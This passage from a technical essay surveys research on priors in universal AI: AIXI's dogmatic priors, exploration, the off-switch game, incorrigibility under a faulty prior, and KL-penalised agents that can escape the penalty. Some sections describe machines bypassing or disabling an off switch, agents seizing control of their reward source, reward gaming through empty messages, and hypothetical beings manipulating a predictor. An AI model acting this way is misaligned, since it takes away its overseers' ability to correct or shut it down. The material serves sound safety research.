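The same mixture would do little harm to a predictor. The ordinary mixture has a weight of 0.005 in it, so the regret bound limits the extra loss to −log₂ 0.005, or about 7.6 bits, on any data. Someone outside could also easily correct the agent by forcing it to disobey once. Hell gives zero probability to any positive reward after disobedience, so if the agent received one, the weight on hell would fall to zero.

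Leike and Hutter note that dogmatic priors can trap Bayesian agents in general, not only AIXI, if the designer can reweight the hypotheses freely. The main exception is a class of environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. In these environments, a Bayesian agent approaches optimal behaviour, provided it looks further ahead as time goes on.

### No invariance theorem for agents

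The dogmatic prior rules out an invariance theorem for AIXI like the one that holds for predictors. For any computable policy and any margin, some universal prior makes AIXI's expected total reward match that policy's to within the margin in every environment. So unless we know which universal machine defines an AIXI agent's prior, we know almost nothing about what the agent will do.

Under any of these priors, AIXI's estimate of how much reward its own policy will bring converges to the true value, but it may never learn how much reward other policies would have brought.

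The result also undermines a well-known definition of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

where w(ν) is the weight of environment ν and V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that π earns there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same prior as the agent. To make it fail, look at the first action it takes and imagine an environment that pays 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. Put a weight of 0.99 on this environment and 0.01 on the ordinary mixture. Under the new prior, which is still universal, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.99. There is likewise a universal prior under which doing nothing comes as close as one likes to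 the top score.

A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, doesn't depend on the prior. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too, because for any policy and any rival there is an environment where the policy earns more reward than the rival.

AIXI's defenders now state its optimality more carefully. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, still treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. It specifies that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, and it accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As a remedy, it suggests training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This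 replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a dataset, and other people can at least inspect the dataset.

### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter concede that the machines behind both of their priors are unnatural. Their theorems give no reason to think that a designer would pick a bad universal prior by accident, but they show that such priors exist, so universality alone does not guarantee a good prior. A guarantee would also require specifying which machines are natural.

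One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a reference machine can each run the other's programs using a short interpreter. This would limit how much bias a designer could build in, but Leike and Hutter point out that it only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

The test might not even exclude dogmatic priors. By the paper's own bounds, a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 can run the reference machine's programs with an interpreter of 7 bits. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the reference machine needs an interpreter about as long as a description of the reference machine, the policy and ε. Both interpreters would be short for a dogma as simple as "always press A". The test works better against the indifference prior, whose machine needs an interpreter as long as the agent's lifetime.

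In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He let each universal machine simulate others, with a higher probability where the interpreter is shorter, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists. Averaging over machines doesn't single out a natural class either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves this with an argument closely related to the step that lets Leike and Hutter add hell to a universal mixture.

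### Exploration and its cost

An obvious remedy for an agent that never tries the alternatives is to make it explore. Theorists measure success by asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best achievable from its current situation. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only on average over time. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is even weakly optimal across all computable environments, which refuted a conjecture of Hutter's about AIXI. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports that proof and constructs an agent that achieves weak asymptotic optimality by adding exploration.

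Several methods of exploring have some kind of guarantee:

- An agent called BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and that threshold falls over time. It is weakly optimal whichever universal machine defines its prior.
- Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the posterior, acts as if that environment were real for a while, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in 101 would come from the ordinary mixture, and the agent would then be free to disobey. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal.
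- An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis still in play, so it goes towards what it doesn't know. According to Cohen and colleagues, its guarantee covers only a restricted set of environments.

Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the impossibility proof covers only agents that never act at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that explores at random and is strongly asymptotically optimal under the usual kind of discounting.

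None of this protects an agent from irreversible mistakes. This kind of optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its present position, so an agent caught in an inescapable trap counts as optimal because nothing it could do would help. The 2019 paper gives the example of an agent that destroys itself at the first step and meets the standard from then on. Leike shows that Thompson sampling also keeps total losses small compared with the time elapsed, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

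Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability one, an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment gives near-maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely many times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but would give maximal reward forever after one more try. An agent with a guarantee for all computable environments can't ignore this possibility, so it must keep trying everything. If each attempt at something dangerous carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

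One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

A dogmatic agent that obeys because of an imaginary hell has so far seen the same evidence as one that obeys because the hell is real, so neither can tell whether exploring would free it or destroy it. Cohen and colleagues therefore think it may be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

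The proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from letting the mentor choose an action, the more often it does so. The proofs show that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often. Its safety depends on the mentor, and it isn't guaranteed to discover anything better that the mentor would never try.

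### Newer universal agents

Recent work has mostly changed the agent without refuting Leike and Hutter's theorems. One line of research addresses the problem, raised by Soares and Fallenstein, of an agent that is part of the world it models. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If the prior gives some weight to the truth, a condition called a grain of truth, the agents' predictions converge on what actually happens, but their conduct is guaranteed to converge only to a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. A dogmatic agent seems to fit that description, since its forecasts are right about everything it sees.

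Predicting its own actions can also keep an agent from learning a simple rule. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider a version of AIXI that uses a universal prior over the whole record of actions and results. They place it in an environment that returns the agent's last action as its reward. A person would see the rule at once, but for some sequences of actions the agent never settles on it. Those sequences are uncomputable, and in the proof an adversary picks them, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the agent would produce one itself. They also show that rescaling the prior so that its probabilities add up to one restores learning in deterministic environments.

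*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the strongest recent guarantee. Its agent predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best available, as long as its prior contains a grain of truth. The sizes of the prior's weights don't matter, so constant exploration gives this agent a kind of independence from its prior that AIXI lacks.

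With a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001. Suppose the agent has two actions, uses the largest τ allowed, and is in an environment where one of the actions is always fatal. Even if it otherwise always chose correctly, it would pick the fatal action once every 2,000 steps on average, and its chance of surviving 10,000 steps would be less than 1%.

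## Priors over what people want and what they would do

The agents in those proofs receive a reward and do not have to check whether it measures the right thing. Designers who doubt they can write down what people want can instead give a machine a prior over possible goals and let it learn from what people do. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses this approach, which it calls value learning. *Superintelligence 21*, notes from an online reading group on the book, lists as an open question what kind of prior, over what kind of values, such a machine should have.

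Much of the theory since then concerns assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one payoff but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts from a prior over the person's goals and updates it on the person's actions. Theorists usually assume that the person's real goal comes from the same distribution that the machine uses as its prior, and that the person and the machine both know this distribution. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes this assumption.

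### A reason to leave the off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very small assistance game. A machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The person knows U, but the machine has only a prior over it.

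Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the person always chooses correctly, its options are worth:

act at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

switch off: 0

propose and wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting beats acting by 6, which is the expected loss that the person prevents. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is:

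Δ = min { P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

Here that is the smaller of 7 and 6. If the person is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The machine doesn't need a built-in tendency to obey, because the person's decision gives it useful information.

The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes. The table uses the same payoffs.

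| Machine's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

With the fallible person, the machine bypasses the switch once its probability goes above about 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off. Ignoring the person is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

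In the paper's simulations, the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. In the model, the person's decision is the only source of information about U. A machine with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

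A correct prior and a rational person are not enough either, if each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine with some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version the code suits. Running 1.0 code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running 2.0 code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. If all four cases are equally likely and the machine always asks before running the code, the pair can expect at most 1. If it runs 1.0 code without asking and asks about 2.0 code, they can expect 1.75.

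### When the true goal is missing from the prior

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if the machine's model of the person is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for this kind of assistance game. In his scenario, the person's preferences depend on a hidden number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Partway along the risky route, the person can order a shutdown, which is worth 0. The person knows θ and recommends an action at each step, and the machine assumes these recommendations are right at least 99% of the time.

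There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine values the risky route at 2 + 52θ.

| | Safe route | Shutdown | Risky route if θ = 0 | Risky route if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0 | 2 | −50 |
| Value according to the faulty machine | 1 | 0 | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine has the right prior over θ, but neither of its two hypotheses gives the risky route a value of −50. It therefore takes the risky route whatever the person recommends. If the person orders a shutdown, the machine can only interpret the order as one of the person's rare mistakes, because shutting down is a bad choice under both hypotheses. The machine assigns zero probability to the action being harmful, so by the formula for Δ it gains nothing by waiting even for a person who never makes mistakes, and loses by waiting for one who sometimes does.

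In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the expected payoff. With ideal advice, the other cases contribute 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.45. The total is −1.05, so no advice from the person could make this machine worth running.

Carey next supposes that the machine's code forces it to obey a shutdown order. The person can then recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the machine goes the other way. This is worth 1 with a sound machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if some path to the risky payoff avoids the place where the person can order a shutdown, the faulty machine takes it. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because it makes sound machines shut down too. Carey also tries making the shutdown reward exactly equal to the reward the machine expected from continuing. That works if the detour slightly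 reduces the machine's reward, but fails if the detour slightly increases it.

Checking the machine's predictions may not reveal the fault. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a machine observe a person for a while and defer to them permanently if it predicts their choices badly. Carey imagines a machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It predicts perfectly that the person will take the action with that label, so it passes the test, and then it takes the bad action.

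Carey picked these numbers to make the failure vivid, so they are not evidence of how often real programmers would make such a mistake. His main point is that people need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, so it should not depend on an error-free prior. He would prefer a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove it.

A longer list of possible goals helps only with some errors. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, an assistance-game system that helped Minecraft players when there were more than 10^400 possible goals. Giving Carey's faulty machine just as many positive values of θ would not have helped, because the sign error would have spoiled all of them.

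In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) compared several proposals and found none that gave machines an incentive to accept correction in every plausible toy example. Their own algorithm requires the machine to ensure that the person asks for a shutdown whenever one is needed. Whether one is needed depends on the person's true preferences, and that information is still missing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes a working off switch one of the machine's goals, so that obedience doesn't depend on uncertainty about preferences. That paper also proves that neither obedience nor benefit implies the other in general.

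### Why simplicity cannot separate goals from mistakes

A machine that learns goals by watching people has to decide which of their actions were mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that behaviour alone cannot determine which were, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which stands for the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. If the person's behaviour is π, any pair with p(R) = π explains it. Consider a shopper who buys chocolate every week. The machine could explain this in several ways:

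- She wants exactly what she does, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these purchases whatever her goals are.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and she always picks the worst available action.
- She likes chocolate but would rather eat less of it, and she gives in to temptation.

Most people would find the last explanation the most sensible, but all four predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and even then the explanations fit equally well.

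Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the shopper's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Running a planner on a goal also reproduces the behaviour, so no planner and goal together can be much shorter than that. The first three explanations each add only a few instructions to that program, for a total of perhaps 1,010 bits. The sensible explanation must also specify which purchases were lapses and how strong the temptation was. If that brings its total to 1,200 bits, a simplicity prior gives it 2^−190 times the weight of each of the others.

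Even if the machine reached the sensible explanation, another would predict the same behavior. In it, the shopper's goals are reversed and her planner pursues the opposite of any goal it receives, so the two reversals cancel out. Describing them takes only a few extra bits, so the prior gives her goals and their exact opposite similar weight.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that many reward functions can produce the same expert behaviour even when the observer knows how the expert plans. Those reward functions agree on what the expert should do in the observed environment, whereas the shopper's possible goals would lead a helpful machine to take opposite actions.

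Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer, and support this with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person over time.

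The conjecture could be wrong. A person's real goals and biases produce their behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour may well contain those goals and biases. The sensible explanation would then need no extra bits, but it would only be as simple as the other explanations and its own mirror image.

Another objection is that the argument, if sound, would also undermine physics. A physicist could include the starting state of the universe in the laws of nature for a few extra bits, and nobody thinks this is a problem for physics. But the physicist needs only predictions, and both versions make the same ones. A machine meant to help the shopper has to act on her goals, including in situations where her past behaviour is a poor guide.

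Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that people do infer each other's goals and often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. One practical way to supply them is to record people's behaviour on tasks where researchers already know the rewards and learn from those examples how behaviour relates to rewards, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. The assumptions then come from whoever decides what the rewards were. This seems reasonable for everyday tasks, but it is harder to apply to a person's deepest goals, where nobody knows the correct rewards.

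The result also affects the Off-Switch Game, where the machine waits because it takes the person's decision as evidence of what the person wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that designers have to build this premise in, because the machine cannot learn both people's goals and their degree of rationality from behaviour alone. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that these machines are uncertain about which utility function a person has but assume that the person has one. If some human values cannot be compared on a single scale, every hypothesis in the prior is false.

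### Staying close to trusted people

Designers can avoid inferring goals by having a machine predict what trusted people would do. They can then train an agent to seek reward while penalising it for departing from the prediction. Developers of language models have commonly done this in reinforcement learning, with the pretrained model as the predictor. The usual penalty is the KL divergence between the agent's policy π and the imitator ξ:

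KL(π ‖ ξ) = the average, when π acts, of log₂ ( π(actions) / ξ(actions) )

An agent that always does something to which the imitator gave a probability of 1/1,024 pays 10 bits.

The KL penalty measures the agent's distance from the imitator, which may differ from its distance from the people being imitated. Suppose a trusted engineer would never delete the backups, but the imitator gives deletion a 1% chance and the agent deletes them 1% of the time. The agent receives no penalty because it matches the imitator, although its KL divergence from the engineer is infinite.

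Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that the problem is severe for an ideal Bayesian imitator with the Solomonoff prior. Let E be an event that happens now for the first time, U the agent's utility function, h the history so far, and v any target below the highest utility the agent could expect. Then some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies, over the whole of the agent's remaining life:

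KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(E) + K(U) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

K is Kolmogorov complexity, so each term is a program length in bits. The constant d covers a search routine, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The search uses the number v · ξ(h) to recognize a good enough policy. The bound does not depend on how safely the trusted people behaved.

This matters if the agent's utility function is flawed. An agent that maximises total reward might get the most reward by taking control of whatever sets it, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

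### The twin hypotheses

The imitator's hypotheses are programs that predict the trusted people's actions. Each program ν has a slightly longer twin, ν′, which behaves like ν until E happens and then follows the high-reward policy π. Let Δ now be the number of extra bits this takes. The prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^−Δ times that of ν.

Like the hell in a dogmatic prior, the twin keeps its relative weight until E happens, because it makes the same predictions as the original. When E does happen, the twins together hold more than 2^−Δ of the total weight, and all of them predict π. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it:

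ξ(actions) > 2^−Δ · π(actions)

Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives a total cost of less than Δ bits.

Suppose the difference is 60 bits. The twins then have a combined weight of at least 2^−60, or about one in 1.15 quintillion, so anyone sampling actions from the imitator would practically never see it follow them. But a reward-seeking agent doesn't sample at random. It can follow π while diverging from the imitator by at most 60 bits in total, or 41.6 nats, the unit that uses natural logarithms. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 60 bits is roughly the divergence from forcing four tokens when the imitator assigns every token the same probability.

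The agent uses these 60 bits only once. Averaged over the next million steps, they come to 0.00006 bits per step. If the designer allowed an average of 0.01 bits per step, the total allowance would reach 60 bits after 6,000 steps. If its goal isn't urgent, the agent can also imitate people without using any bits while it waits for a suitable event.

More data hardly help, because they only use up simple events, and the agent then has to wait for a slightly more complex one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The passage of time alone produces such events. For example, after a billion steps, the agent has not yet reached step 10^12, which takes very few symbols to describe.

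The term K(v · ξ(h)) may also grow with the record, but slowly. There is always a target of at least half the best achievable utility that makes v · ξ(h) a power of two, and the length of that number's description grows roughly with the logarithm of the record's length in bits.

The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can compute and an agent able to find the high-reward policy, so it does not establish that any existing model is dangerous. If the bound were tight, a lifetime limit well below 60 bits would also exclude the policy in this example, but the agent could then improve only slightly on the people it imitates.

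### The silent teacher

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was near the state of the art at the time but is now far behind it. In written conversations of 256 tokens, the base model played a student and the agent played the teacher. A small language model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The base model also served as the imitator, and the agent kept its total KL divergence from the imitator within a limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

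The agent learned to send empty messages. When the teacher's message was empty, the student's reply tended to be empty too, which scored a neutral 0.5, and shorter messages allowed more of them to fit into 256 tokens. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to start a run of empty messages. The base model then gave further empty messages a higher probability, so the agent could continue using almost none of its remaining budget. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably.

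A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to settle on behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that a real teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you" in even one conversation in 22,000. So the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the imitator.

When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the same limit on total divergence, which halved the average allowed per token. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. The researchers concluded that developers should watch the total divergence, not the average per token.

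The experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It did not involve an unprecedented event. It also could not test the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple because they maximise reward, since silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward. It did show an agent using a modest budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour that would be rare in people.

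### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a remedy. The imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person. It includes a hypothesis if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses at least as probable as it, itself included. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

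For instance, if one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time.

In an ordinary Bayesian mixture, a twin that predicts a bad action adds to that action's probability. When the imitator takes the minimum over hypotheses instead, an extra hypothesis can lower the probability but never raise it. As long as the true hypothesis about the person is in the set, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the person has of taking it, so a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. If the person would never delete the backups, the agent cannot do so under any finite KL limit.

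The true hypothesis stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. With w at 1/1,000 and α at 1/100,000, this is 99%. A smaller α is safer but means more questions. The proofs limit them as follows, where q is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions:

expected sum of q³ over all time ≤ |A| · α^−3 · (24/w + 12)

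Because the sum is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often. But with these values and two actions, the theorem only limits the sum to about 4.8 × 10^19, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than anyone could wait.

It did much better in a toy simulation. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers 531,441 hypotheses about how the agent chooses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run and lost no clients. A client wanted a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help at about 4% of those steps.

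That simulation works because its hypotheses fit in a small table. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say that nobody knows how to approximate the method for a large language model, so they could not test their remedy. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the leading hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same important hypothesis. Bengio's later proposal, Scientist AI, also faces the difficulty of finding the hypotheses that matter.

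Someone must also be available to answer questions well for as long as the system runs. Designers have to choose α without knowing the prior weight of the truth, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general advice on how to estimate that weight. Their guarantees also require the person's actual policy to be among the hypotheses, an assumption they consider unrealistic in many settings.

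## Does a universal prior favour hypotheses that contain agents?

In the twin-hypothesis proof, each harmful program contained an instruction to change its behaviour after some event. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior may also give a lot of weight to programs that begin to harm their user even though they contain no such instruction. These programs describe whole universes, and the harm comes from intelligent beings who evolve in them and work out that somebody elsewhere is using the prior. Christiano called a prior with this property "malign".

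No experiment bears directly on the argument, because nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior and search it for such beings. Most of the debate has taken place in forum posts, ten of which appear in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong.

### The argument in six steps

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument at length. In outline, it runs:

1. The Solomonoff prior weights a program by its length alone, so a short program keeps its weight however long it takes to run.
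2. Some short programs describe entire universes in which intelligent life evolves.
3. Some of those beings would discover that their universe has simple laws and therefore carries weight in the prior. If people elsewhere use the prior to make decisions, the beings could gain by influencing them.
4. To do so, they would work out the simplest ways of reading a string of bits from their universe and control what appears there. They would write out the data that some user has already collected, followed by the forecast they want that user to believe.
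5. A program that runs their universe and reads out this message may be shorter than any program that describes the user's world directly.
6. The user's forecast would then depend mostly on what those beings want.

Xu explains the surprising fifth step with an imaginary programming language in which programmers must type every character of a command ten times. Text in quotation marks is exempt, and the language has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as ordinary Python. For almost any task, the shortest program is therefore an exec command followed by a normal Python program in quotation marks. If the awkward language had security features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them. The fifth step involves a similar detour through the other universe.

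For the second step, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. A program for it can be as short as 6 bytes or as long as 96, depending on the programming language. Xu allows 4 bytes of real information for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for a way of reading the result. He rounds this up to about 16 bytes and gives a range of 10 to 1,000. The 8 bytes come from his guess that some pattern in an 8-by-8 square would eventually give rise to intelligent life.

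### Where the savings would come from

A short program for another universe isn't enough, because the beings in it still have to find the user. Suppose a learner is predicting the output of a camera on Earth. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the program must specify | Direct description | Through another universe |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the other universe | – | 150 bits |
| Where to read the message | – | 40 bits |
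| That the beings try this at all | – | 10 bits |
| Laws of our universe | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Which camera, and how to read it | 300 bits | 60 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 660 bits |

The last saving is the important one. The direct program has to pick out the camera from every place in the universe that could supply bits, including the insides of stars. The beings need to consider only sensors whose data feed an important decision that somebody is making with this prior. This narrowing is called the "anthropic update". Xu guesses at the size of two parts of it. The beings could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, because the others would use reference machines on which the beings' own universe is complicated. They could also ignore all but one in a thousand decisions. By these guesses, the two parts together save 30 to 40 bits.

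In the table, the detour adds 200 bits and saves 240, so the indirect program starts with about a trillion times the weight of the direct one. If finding the camera took the beings 110 bits instead of 60, the direct program would have about a thousand times the weight of the indirect one. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to say which program is shorter.

In Charlie Steiner's 2022 estimate, the answer depends on how many others use the prior. If every comparable sensor in our universe feeds a Solomonoff learner, the beings have no shorter list of sensors to search. They need the full 300 bits to find the camera, and the indirect program grows to 900 bits. If only one person ever uses the prior, for something momentous, they need almost no bits to find that person. Steiner had expected to show that the prior was safe, but concluded that the first important use would probably be open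 to manipulation.

The two programs keep their relative weights until the decision arrives, as a twin and its original do. If the beings then made a false forecast, the learner would give the real outcome a probability of about one in a trillion, using the figures in the table.

The regret bound limits how often this can happen. If the 700-bit direct program predicts perfectly, the learner loses at most about 700 bits in total. It loses at least about 10 bits each time it gives the truth less than one chance in a thousand, so it can make at most about 70 such errors. So few errors would be excellent in weather forecasting, but the beings could save their false forecasts for irreversible decisions, or for questions on which the learner never finds out the answer. The bound also assumes a computable world, and a world whose events depend on a Solomonoff learner's predictions is not computable.

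### Could the beings carry it out?

Xu argues that predicting well and then misleading doesn't require a longer program here than simply predicting well, as it did with the twins, because the beings choose that strategy themselves and nobody has to write it into the program.

The beings also can't see which part of their universe the machine reads. Suppose the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which might write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That gives 3^80 possible combinations, and guessing the right one takes about 127 bits. With 127 bits in the second row of the table, the indirect program would be 47 bits longer than the direct one. Christiano replies that the direct program has the same difficulty, since hardly any reading rule picks out the pixels of one camera. Beings who set out to be read could signal in many places at once, and he thinks they would match far more of the possible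 rules. He concedes that they would appear late in their universe's history, when there is much more for a rule to pick out.

Civilisations might also want different things, so that their influences cancel out. Xu answers that prior weight falls so steeply with program length that the simplest civilisation may dominate. If 100 civilisations had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1%, which would reduce its weight by about 7 bits.

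In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic doubt. The beings live inside a computer program, and no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so they can't compute what its users will conclude or simulate a world in which somebody uses it. They could simulate people who use a computable substitute, but practical people would choose one that favours fast programs. The beings couldn't influence that prior, because a program that has to run an entire universe is slow. If they did simulate a user whose calculation included their own universe, the simulation would always lag behind, and they would learn what to write only after it was too late to write it.

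Steiner had already suggested a partial way round this. The beings could simulate the user's world until somebody first consults the prior, and then stop. To follow events beyond that point, they could simulate what would happen after each possible answer, with a penalty of one bit for each bit of the answer. The direct program can't compute the answers either, so it has the same penalty.

This works only if the user somehow has the real prior. Defenders of the argument say that, when the user has a substitute, influence requires much less than a full simulation. An adviser competing with nine others for a government's trust can guess how officials will judge them without building a copy of the government. Xu adds that such research takes a roughly fixed amount of effort, so beings with many possible targets might find it worthwhile. These replies make it plausible that partial knowledge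 could be enough, but nobody has shown that it would be here. The objection from nostalgebraist still applies to any version of the argument that ignores the difference between the real prior and a usable one.

### A simpler simulation argument

If beings elsewhere run many simulations of people making important decisions, any careful reasoner should wonder whether it is in one. On this view, the Solomonoff prior has no special defect. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, agrees that Solomonoff's mathematics is unnecessary, but he thinks the simpler argument shows how people could go wrong by trusting an honest predictor.

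In his story, a superintelligent oracle always gives its best prediction. People ask it whether their president, looking back in ten years, will approve of having fought a neighbouring alien civilisation or of having accepted its demands. On an ordinary assessment, war would turn out better. But simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also infers that the most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. Those simulators would show it an approving president only if it recommended giving in, so it recommends giving in.

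Matolcsi blames two things, the first of which is that the oracle and the people it advises have different evidence. A farmer whose planet the oracle has given away can reasonably object that nobody would simulate his whole life just to influence an oracle. A probability that is right given the oracle's evidence may be wrong given his, so the oracle can't be defended on the grounds that any rational reasoner in its position would assign the same probability.

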